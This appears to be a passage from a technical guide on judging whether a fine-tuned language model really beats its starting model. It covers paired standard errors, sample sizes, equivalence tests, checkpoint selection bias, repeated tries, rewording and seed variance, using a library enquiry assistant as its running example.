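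*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range when human grades are scarce. This reduces the variance of the estimate but adds a small bias. Another version estimates the error rates separately for different groups of answers, which is useful when a judge is good at spotting irrelevant replies but bad at spotting wrong fees.

### Where to set the threshold

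Many automated graders return a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose the threshold that separates failures from good answers. The usual default is 0.50, which may be a bad choice. Husain and Saha describe a grader that scores every failure at 0.40 and every good answer at 0.10. The default would miss every failure, while a threshold of 0.30 would separate the two groups perfectly.

In practice the scores overlap, so a lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. Recall is the share of failures that the grader catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. Husain and Saha compared six decision models on 100 human-labelled records of an apartment-letting assistant. They wanted at least 80 per cent on both measures, which three of the six models could reach at some threshold. They recommend five-fold cross-validation, which means choosing the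 threshold on four-fifths of the labelled examples, testing it on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every fifth has served as the test. A hundred examples is still a small number for this, especially if few are failures.

The right balance depends on what happens to flagged replies. The library can accept many false alarms about fines if a colleague reviews every flagged reply before it goes out, but if the system discards flagged replies automatically, false alarms leave readers without answers.

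Precision also changes as the system improves. When 27 per cent of answers are bad, about 82 per cent of the library judge's alarms are correct. If the developer reduces the failure rate to 5 per cent and the judge stays the same, only 39 per cent of alarms will be correct, and staff may start ignoring them. If the developer then moves the threshold, the judge's sensitivity and specificity will change, so the developer has to measure both again on human-graded answers that weren't used to choose the new threshold.

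## Is the fine-tuned model better than the one it started from?

Suppose the library's graders find that the fine-tuned model answers 152 of 200 held-out questions well, or 76 per cent. The library can't conclude from that score that fine-tuning helped, because the starting model might have scored the same. It has to test an alternative on the same questions, and what any difference means depends on which alternative it picks.

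### Better than what?

The simplest comparison is to run the model with the adapter on and off, keeping the prompt, search results, temperature and graders the same. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the adapter. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested eight small models this way, under two prompts, on extracting merchant details from bank transactions. All 16 combinations of model and prompt improved, by 0.21 to 0.92 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The combination that scored highest before training gained the least. The model that gained 0.92 must have started at 0.08 or lower, so it had been getting almost nothing right.

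A starting model can score badly for reasons that a better prompt would fix. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), Gemma 2 9B solved maths problems but scored zero because it wrapped its answers in formatting marks that the receiving program couldn't read. A prompt that forbade the marks raised accuracy to about 80 per cent without any training. Training can also fix formatting, which makes a gain look more impressive than it is. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that a model gained 59.6 points on common-sense questions, 38.2 of them from putting answers in the expected format.

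The library should therefore also compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model under a carefully written prompt that sets out the tone, says when to refer a question to the desk, and includes a few good staff replies. If the prompted starting model does as well, the library doesn't need the adapter. The developer should vary the number of examples, since a few can be worse than none. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's performance dropped sharply with a few examples and partly recovered with more.

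To compare the models fairly, evaluators should give each one, including the fine-tuned model, the prompt that works best for it, chosen on questions outside the test. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) found that new prompts often did little to improve fine-tuned models, and that one of them, a version of GPT-4.1 Nano, performed worse when the prompt differed from the one used in training.

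Researchers often neglect the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than official or standardised tests had found, and in several cases even the trained model scored lower than the starting model had in those tests. But Chandak and colleagues compared published figures from different test set-ups and didn't rerun the models. A better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too, so the analysis shows that the claimed gains were poorly supported but doesn't prove that the training had no effect.

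A third comparison is with whatever readers use now, such as an older chatbot or emails to the enquiry desk. The fine-tuned model could beat its starting model easily and still be worse than the desk.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose the starting model, with the same prompt, gets 140 of the 200 questions right. The fine-tuned model is then ahead by 12 questions, or 6 percentage points. Another 200 questions would have given a different gap, and the standard error measures how much the gap typically varies from one set of questions to another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies formulas that are standard in other sciences, treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger population of similar questions. Most later work on language models follows this approach.

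Each question scores 1 or 0. If the model's true success rate is $p$, the variance of one score is $p-p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the average is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives 3.2 points for the starting model and 3.0 for the fine-tuned one. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, their variances would simply add:

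$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}=4.4\text{ points}.$$

But the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The unpaired formula ignores this. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question:

| | Starting model right | Starting model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned model right** | 122 | 30 |
| **Fine-tuned model wrong** | 18 | 30 |

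The difference is +1 on the $b=30$ questions that only the fine-tuned model got right, −1 on the $c=18$ that only the starting model got right, and 0 on the other 152. The average difference is $(b-c)/n$, the average squared difference is $(b+c)/n$, and the standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.24-0.0036}{200}}=3.4\text{ points}.$$

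A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the interval for the gain is −0.7 to 12.7 points. The unpaired formula would have given −2.7 to 14.7.

### What the library may conclude

The best estimate is a gain of 6 points, but the data are also compatible with a gain of 12 points or no gain, so the library can't claim at the conventional 5 per cent level that fine-tuning improved the model. McNemar's test, which uses only the 48 questions on which the models disagreed, leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11 per cent of the time.

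The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning did nothing. If every possible split of the disagreements was equally plausible before the test, the probability that the fine-tuned model is better is now 96 per cent. That calculation gives no special weight to the possibility that the adapter makes no difference, so a sceptic would get a lower figure. Using the adapter is a reasonable bet if it costs nothing to run and passes the other checks, but the library should test more questions first if it would have to retrain the adapter every time the rules change.

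Intervals based on the normal distribution, like the one above, are slightly too narrow for small tests. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that "95 per cent" intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. At 200 questions the error is minor. With 20, the interval can extend past 100 per cent or, after a perfect score, have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, for a single score and Bayesian intervals for comparisons.

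The interval also does not account for graders' mistakes or the chance that another training run would have produced a better or worse model.

### Question noise and answer noise

If the library ran the test again with the same 200 questions, the scores would still change a little, because the models choose words partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this answer noise from question noise, which comes from which questions happened to be drawn. The variances of the two add up to the total variance. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the answer noise but not the question noise.

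Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that answer noise was usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect only differences of 11 points or more between models that solve about half the problems. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this minimum to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's rule of thumb for tests with one answer per question is that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The library's figures, 3.4 and 3.2, fit this rule.

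Averaging is less attractive when people grade the answers. Suppose answer noise makes up 0.16 of the library's per-question variance of 0.236. Asking every question five times would reduce the standard error from 3.4 to 2.3 points, but the graders would have to read 2,000 answers. Spreading those 2,000 answers over 1,000 questions would reduce it to 1.5 points. Repeating questions makes sense when a program grades the answers or the library has no more questions to add.

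Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce answer noise, even though it seems to take less compute. The model may then always get a question right that it used to get right 60 per cent of the time, and always miss one that it used to get right 40 per cent of the time. This turns answer noise into question noise, which averaging repeated answers can't reduce, and the test no longer measures the model at the temperature readers will use.

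Error bars based only on reruns leave out question noise. They are suitable if the library cares only about these 200 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The library wants to know generalized accuracy, since next month's readers will ask other questions.

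The choice of prompt and judge adds errors that more questions don't reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors in tests of safety and political ideology were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large as it looked. (Kaplan cites the shortfall as 40 to 60 per cent, perhaps from an earlier version.) In the safety test, most of the error left out of the ordinary figures came from the choice of LLM judge, a problem *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also analyses. With more data, the ordinary interval narrows around the result from one particular judge and prompt. In another of Messing's tests, LLM judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, "95 per cent" intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained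 the average result across three judges and five prompts only 78 per cent of the time.

The correction is much smaller where no judge is involved. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing attributed only 2.7 per cent of the variance to the prompt. The library used human grades, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of LLM judge, but it still applies to only one prompt. Repeating part of the test with a second prompt would show whether the gain depends on the prompt.

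### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the 200 questions are independent. If they consist of 40 groups of five, such as five versions of a question about renewals, they provide less information, just as similar questions do in a spot check. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

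where $d_i$ is the difference on question $i$, $\bar d$ is the average difference and $g$ runs over the groups. If the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the library's standard error rises from 3.4 to 4.6 points and the interval widens to between −3 and 15.

The effect of grouping can be even larger. On DROP, a benchmark that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. On another reading benchmark, the clustered error was only 10 per cent larger. An equivalent remedy is to resample whole groups and see how much the result varies, as Kaplan does with groups of six paraphrases.

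### How many questions to ask

The library could have predicted that 200 questions would probably be too few. With a standard error of 3.4 points, the true gain must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or 9.6 points, for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a significant gain. If the true gain is 6 points, that chance is about 41 per cent.

Miller's formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gain of $\delta$, with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, is

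$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right).$$

$\omega^2$ is the question noise in the difference, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' answer noise, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers each gives per question. With one answer from each model, the bracket is roughly the share of questions on which the models disagree, which you can estimate from a small pilot. At the library's value of 0.236, detecting a gain of 6 points takes about 515 questions, or 34 hours of grading at two minutes an answer. Detecting 3 points takes about 2,100 questions, because halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed.

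The developer has to choose the number of questions before testing, because adding questions until the result becomes significant raises the false-alarm rate above 5 per cent. If the result on the first 200 questions falls just short of significance, it is safer to run the larger test on new questions.

Large automated tests can detect very small changes. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) used a one-sided McNemar's test to detect a 0.79 per cent drop in accuracy (p ≈ 0.00002) after a model had been modified to run faster.

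### Several comparisons at once

The library grades five criteria. If fine-tuning had changed nothing and the criteria were independent, at least one of the five tests would still have a 23 per cent chance ($1-0.95^5$) of looking significant.

Holm's method controls that risk. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, three criteria look significant without a correction, but only the first remains significant under Holm's method. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method would keep all three, because it limits the expected share of false findings among those it accepts rather than the chance of making any false finding. It would be easier for the library to name one main measure in advance, such as the share of answers that pass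 all five criteria, and to treat the separate criteria as clues about where a gain came from.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python package that does most of these calculations. It takes a table of scores for each question and model, and returns the difference, an interval and a p-value, with options for groups and multiple comparisons. Chandrahas used it to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were significant when tested alone with the ordinary formula, but not after Holm's correction for all 36 possible pairs. The analysis was unpaired because the answers to individual questions weren't public, and a paired one might have confirmed some of these gaps.

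### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose the developer compresses the fine-tuned model to run on a cheaper machine, tests both versions and finds no significant difference. The compressed version may still be worse. The fewer questions a test has, the more likely it is to miss a real loss, and a test with 20 questions would usually miss even a serious one.

An equivalence test makes the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual procedure, called TOST, uses two one-sided tests, one for a loss of that size and one for a gain. The models count as equivalent if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. The library has to choose the margin beforehand, based on how large a difference it can tolerate. At 300 questions a week, a margin of 3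 percentage points means accepting up to nine more bad answers each week.

For two equally accurate models that disagree on a share $p_d$ of questions, an 80 per cent chance of passing with margin $m$ requires about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

questions. With a margin of 3 points and the earlier disagreement rate of 24 per cent, that is about 2,300 questions. Compressed models usually resemble their originals more closely. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a median disagreement of 12 per cent in 1,707 comparisons, which would halve the number. Singh's own formula has 0.84 in place of 1.28. This gives equally accurate models only a 60 per cent chance of passing, not the intended 80, so the sample sizes in that paper should be about 39 per cent larger.

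Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance. Two models with similar totals can still differ on many questions. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Similarly, the library's fine-tuned model gained 6 points overall but got 18 questions wrong that the starting model had got right, and somebody should read those answers.

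A difference can be detectable and still too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small fine-tuned model with GPT-4o mini using listeners' ratings on a five-point scale. The 90 per cent interval for the difference in ratings ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the predefined equivalence margin of 0.25. With a margin of 0.20, the models would have failed the equivalence test.

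Some researchers report the smallest margin their data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this but calls the figures exclusion bounds, because a margin chosen after seeing the data can't establish equivalence. The bounds are still useful to a reader who has their own margin.

Sometimes the library needs to show only that the adapter doesn't make answers much worse. If the library had decided in advance to accept the adapter as long as it made answers less than 2 points worse, the original 200 questions would have been enough, because the lower end of the interval is −0.7.

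### Choosing a checkpoint on one set and reporting on another

The training run probably saved several checkpoints, and the developer will want to use the best one. If the developer picks it by its score on the 200 questions, that score is too high, because the winner is partly the checkpoint that happened to be lucky on those questions. Messing gives the expected inflation for $K$ equally good candidates as

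$$E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\times\sigma,$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the noise in each candidate's score. For checkpoints tested on the same questions, only the noise they don't share counts. With eight checkpoints the first factor is 1.42, so if $\sigma$ is 2.1 points the winner looks 3 points better than it is. The starting model had only one attempt, and half of the library's 6-point gain could be an effect of the selection.

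The same thing happens on public leaderboards. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the top score. Using a sample of votes, Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add 45 points to a model's rating, enough to raise its expected win rate against an equally good model from 50 to about 56 per cent. With as many votes as a model typically has at launch, the advantage falls to about 10 points.

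Choosing which results to report can exaggerate a change, just as choosing a checkpoint can. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behavior in a model fine-tuned on harmful advice and selected for further study the two that had changed most clearly. One of them had dropped by about 18 points in that run, but dropped by 12 on newly written questions.

The library therefore needs a validation set as well as its held-out set. The developer can use the validation set as often as necessary to choose the checkpoint, the prompts for both models and the number of examples. After these choices are final, the library reports the result from the held-out set, even if the validation result looked better.

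## Would the result hold if everything were run again?

The library's 6-point gain came from one adapter, which answered each question once, in one wording, on one machine. If the developer repeated the project with the same data and settings, the score would be different, and the interval calculated from the 200 questions covers only part of that difference. Four things can change unintentionally in a rerun, and each needs its own test.

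| What changes | What stays the same | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The random choice of words | Model, wording, server | Share of questions answered well every time |
| The wording of the question | Its meaning, model, server | Share of questions whose grade changes |
| The server's hardware or workload | Model, wording, temperature 0 | Share of answers that differ, and share whose grade differs |
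| The training seed | Data, settings, test | Spread of scores, and agreement question by question |

The noise floor is the spread of scores that appears when nothing of interest has changed. A developer has no good reason to explain a difference smaller than the noise floor.

### Asking the same question again

Suppose the developer asks each question eight times, starting a new conversation each time, and 90 per cent of the answers are good. If every question is equally hard, the chance that a question gets eight good answers is $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent. If nine questions in ten always get good answers and the tenth always gets bad ones, 90 per cent of questions get eight good answers. Any other mix with the same average falls between 43 and 90 per cent. The mix matters because the developer can find and fix a consistent failure, whereas if every question is equally hard, any reader may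 get a bad answer.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced success in all $k$ tries as a measure, usually written pass^k. The older measure, pass@k, is success at least once in $k$ tries. If a question succeeds $c$ times in $n$ recorded tries, the estimates are

$$\text{at least once}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{all of }k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

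which the developer then averages over the questions. The fractions count the ways of picking $k$ of the recorded tries. With 8 successes in 10 tries and $k=3$, all-of-three success is 56/120, or 47 per cent, and at-least-once success is 100 per cent, since there are only two failures to pick. Simply cubing the observed 80 per cent would give 51 per cent, and this shortcut is too high on average.

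At-least-once success suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the version that works. A library reader can't tell which of several closing times is right, so all-of-$k$ success is a better measure there. If eight readers ask about Sunday opening this week, all-of-eight success is the chance that they all get the right answer.

Both formulas assume that one try doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only if earlier tries leave the outside world unchanged. If the library's system could renew books, a renewal on the first try would change the loan record for the second.

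In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models with two agent programs on 500 software repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures. With identical settings, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B. With one of the agent programs, it solved 34.4 per cent of tasks per try, 52.9 per cent at least once in five tries, and 15.5 per cent in all five. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88 and 0.5 per cent. Much of the model's success therefore came from tasks it solved nearly every time.

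*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends looking for such gaps because they show that the tries share something, which could be the task's difficulty but also a prompt template or cached data. Scores often drop steeply when an agent must succeed on all $k$ tries rather than at least one. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another test of programming agents, they fell two- to threefold with $k = 3$.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) may offer the most practical summary for a developer. It sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. At the library, a question the model never answers correctly probably means that a page is missing or outdated, while one it sometimes answers correctly suggests that the model is guessing.

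### Asking in other words

People rarely word a question the same way twice. To test the effect of wording, a developer needs rewordings that ask the same thing as the original. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had a language model write several versions of each question and threw out those that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original. A language model then checked that each version asked for the same information, and a second program checked that the original and the new version implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed that the meaning was the same in 92 to 98 per cent.

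Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, none newer than 2025, on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but grades on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23 per cent of questions, the grade of the original answer differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. Up to 47 per cent of the sets of wordings contained conflicting grades. The researchers therefore also report the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in all of them.

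A measure based on averages can miss this instability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded questions divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. On one of the factual sets, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3 per cent on the original wordings and 51.0 per cent on average across all wordings. The ratio is 0.98, even though 31 per cent of the sets of wordings contained conflicting grades.

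Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring consistency across repeated tries separately for each question. If a model succeeds on a question in a share $\hat p$ of tries, its consistency on that question is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The two versions of the 90 per cent model above would score 0.64 and 1. Across 15 models, the researchers found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability.

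Some of the conflicts that Faghih and colleagues found may have causes other than wording. If 4 per cent of rewordings changed the meaning and each question had five, about 18 per cent of the sets would contain at least one faulty version, though a stricter check with several judges didn't change their conclusions. They ran the models at temperature 0 so that any change would come from the wording, but answers can change at temperature 0 too. The library can correct for this as Lukassen and colleagues did with LLM judges. A colleague writes four rewordings of each of 50 real questions, and another colleague checks them. The developer also asks each question five times in its original wording to see how often the answers change anyway.

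### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

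A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The server's arithmetic routines may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the same question can produce slightly different token probabilities at different times. This usually doesn't change the output, but when the top two tokens are nearly tied, it can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on the new choice.

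Thinking Machines found that the results of a matrix multiplication on a graphics processor changed only with the batch size. When it repeated one multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit. It was testing many engineers' explanation that outputs vary between runs because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

The company then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but these routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

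Fine-tuned models have the same problem. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on school maths and compared its answers to 256 questions processed one at a time and in batches of 32. At temperature 0, 53.8 per cent of the answers differed in at least one token. Only about one token in 150 changed, but the average answer had 119 tokens, so each answer had a roughly even chance of containing a change. Many of the differences were probably harmless changes of wording. Nothing changed in the control runs, where the model processed the same text alone twice, so a developer who tests on an idle server may see identical answers each time and miss the variation that appears once people start using the model.

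A developer can also get stable results by luck. For one model and graphics processor, batch size made no difference with texts of 512 tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 32 made no difference, but batches of 8 slightly altered the figures at more than half of the steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training the model to leave a wider gap between its top two tokens. This reduced the share of differing answers to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent, and no amount of such training could remove the effect completely.

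The effect on scores depends on the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9 points on AIME'24, a maths contest with only 30 problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500. Long reasoning increases the variation because small differences have more chances to change the answer. Two models that didn't reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points on the contest and below 1 on the larger set. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation, but it takes more memory and time. The library's replies are short, so its overall score will probably move by about a point.

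Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 didn't make their agents' scores steadier either. The standard deviation between runs was still 1.0 to 1.8 points. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4 per cent at its recommended temperature to 20.4 per cent at 0, so a developer who chose 0 for repeatability would have tested a much weaker system.

To check the library's server, the developer can ask it the same 100 questions at temperature 0 three times, twice while it is idle and once while a script keeps it busy. Only the answers that differ need grading. The developer should repeat the test after moving to another machine.

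### Training again with another seed

The library will have to retrain whenever its rules change, and the developer wants to know which data and settings work best. For both purposes, they need to know how well the recipe works, and one adapter is a single draw from the models that the recipe can produce. If the library were keeping its present adapter permanently, it would only need to know how that adapter performs.

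Kirouane and Petrocheilos learned this late in their Greek project. Fine-tuning had hardly changed their models' benchmark scores, so they blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more collections. They compared single runs and drew conclusions about which data and recipes were better, assuming that training the same recipe twice would give the same score. Finally, they trained one recipe for the 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed.

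| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 100% |

That 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had measured from single runs, and it overturned five of their written conclusions. Much of the drop came from logic questions, which ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model labelled correctly from 85 to 17 per cent, because it started answering "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos regard this as a shift in the model's default guess rather than a loss of ability.

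They then calculated how many seeds a fair comparison of two recipes would need. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, each recipe needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

training runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points, that is about 11 runs per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They couldn't afford either.

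These numbers are very rough, because three runs are too few to estimate $\sigma$ precisely. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 3 to about 400, rather than 11. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two of the three runs had almost the same score and the third collapsed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may fail this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with almost any failure rate.

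Noise between runs also weakens claims that something has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning, and it scored 69.5, against 69.0 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. They conclude that selecting data did nothing. But if the noise was the same as in the three-seed test, the standard error of the difference between two single runs is about 6 points, so this comparison can't rule out that selection helped or hurt by several points.

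One effect on accuracy survived because it was based on several runs per group. Six models trained only on examples with reasoning averaged 73.6, while nine that received a second round of training with ordinary conversations added averaged 66.7. Randomly dividing the 15 runs would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times (p = 0.0008). However, the two groups used different mixtures of training data versions, which weakens the evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to 0.125, although the stricter test had very little power.

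Other measures were steady across the three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, which the starting model had not done in any of 1,000 cases. Because that measure cannot exceed 100 per cent, the length of the reasoning is better evidence of stability. It ranged from 132 to 152 words, against about 1,000 for the starting model. Both changes are so much larger than the spread between seeds that a single run would have shown them. By contrast, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. A developer therefore has to measure the noise floor separately for each quantity.

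As with the compressed models that Singh tested, similar scores can hide disagreements between seeds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small language model from 2019, with five seeds on 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. Besides the spread of scores, they measured consistency, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer:

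$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[y_i^A=y_i^B\right],$$

where $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are the two models' answers to question $i$. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two seeds gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions.

The same study shows how much the noise floor depends on the training set-up. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation was 0.5 points in the GLUE version and 18.2 in the SuperGLUE version. The SuperGLUE runs used twice the learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. Their recall, the share of examples with a given correct answer that the model identified, also varied enormously, so some runs had probably collapsed into giving the same answer nearly every time. The library can't predict from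 a small classifier's results how much its own adapters will vary, but occasional collapses may be a common pattern.

Seeds also affect the results of safety tests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small models, using five seeds for each combination of model and data and saving a copy after each of five passes. They gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and measured harmfulness as the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

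That comparison used temperature 0.7, so part of the gap may come from random word choice. Random word choice alone would typically spread five scores on 440 requests over less than 5 points. This suggests that the seed contributed too, though this gap was the widest of many. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, so the direction of the main result was more stable than its size. Smaller effects were less certain. Higher temperatures made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

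The library can estimate its own noise floor by training five adapters that differ only in their seed and testing them on the same validation questions. Suppose they score 72, 75, 76, 77 and 80 per cent, a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Part of this is answer noise, which the developer can measure by asking one adapter the same questions five times. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, the seed's share is

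$$\sigma_{\text{seed}}=\sqrt{2.9^2-1.8^2}\approx 2.3\text{ points}.$$

Adding this to the standard error of 3.4 points from the paired comparison widens the interval for the recipe's gain from between −0.7 and 12.7 points to between about −2 and 14. Grading 200 answers from each of five adapters by hand would take 33 hours, so the developer might use questions whose answers a program can check, such as those about opening hours, and grade a smaller sample by hand for tone and completeness.

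### When every run is wrong in the same way

Repeating an experiment doesn't expose a fault that all the runs share. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that fine-tuned models did worse than the starting model on commonsense questions in all 12 runs, with a loss of 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions but requested only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The models had lost points only when they reasoned at length before answering, so the consistent loss across runs wasn't solid evidence that they had forgotten something.

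A gain of 1.7 points on 300 questions is only about five answers, so it is better evidence against a loss than for an improvement. All 12 runs had used the same answer format and been compared with the same starting model, so more seeds would only have made the false loss look more certain. Asking for a single letter isn't always better. On the logic questions, it lowered the starting model's score to 29.6 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

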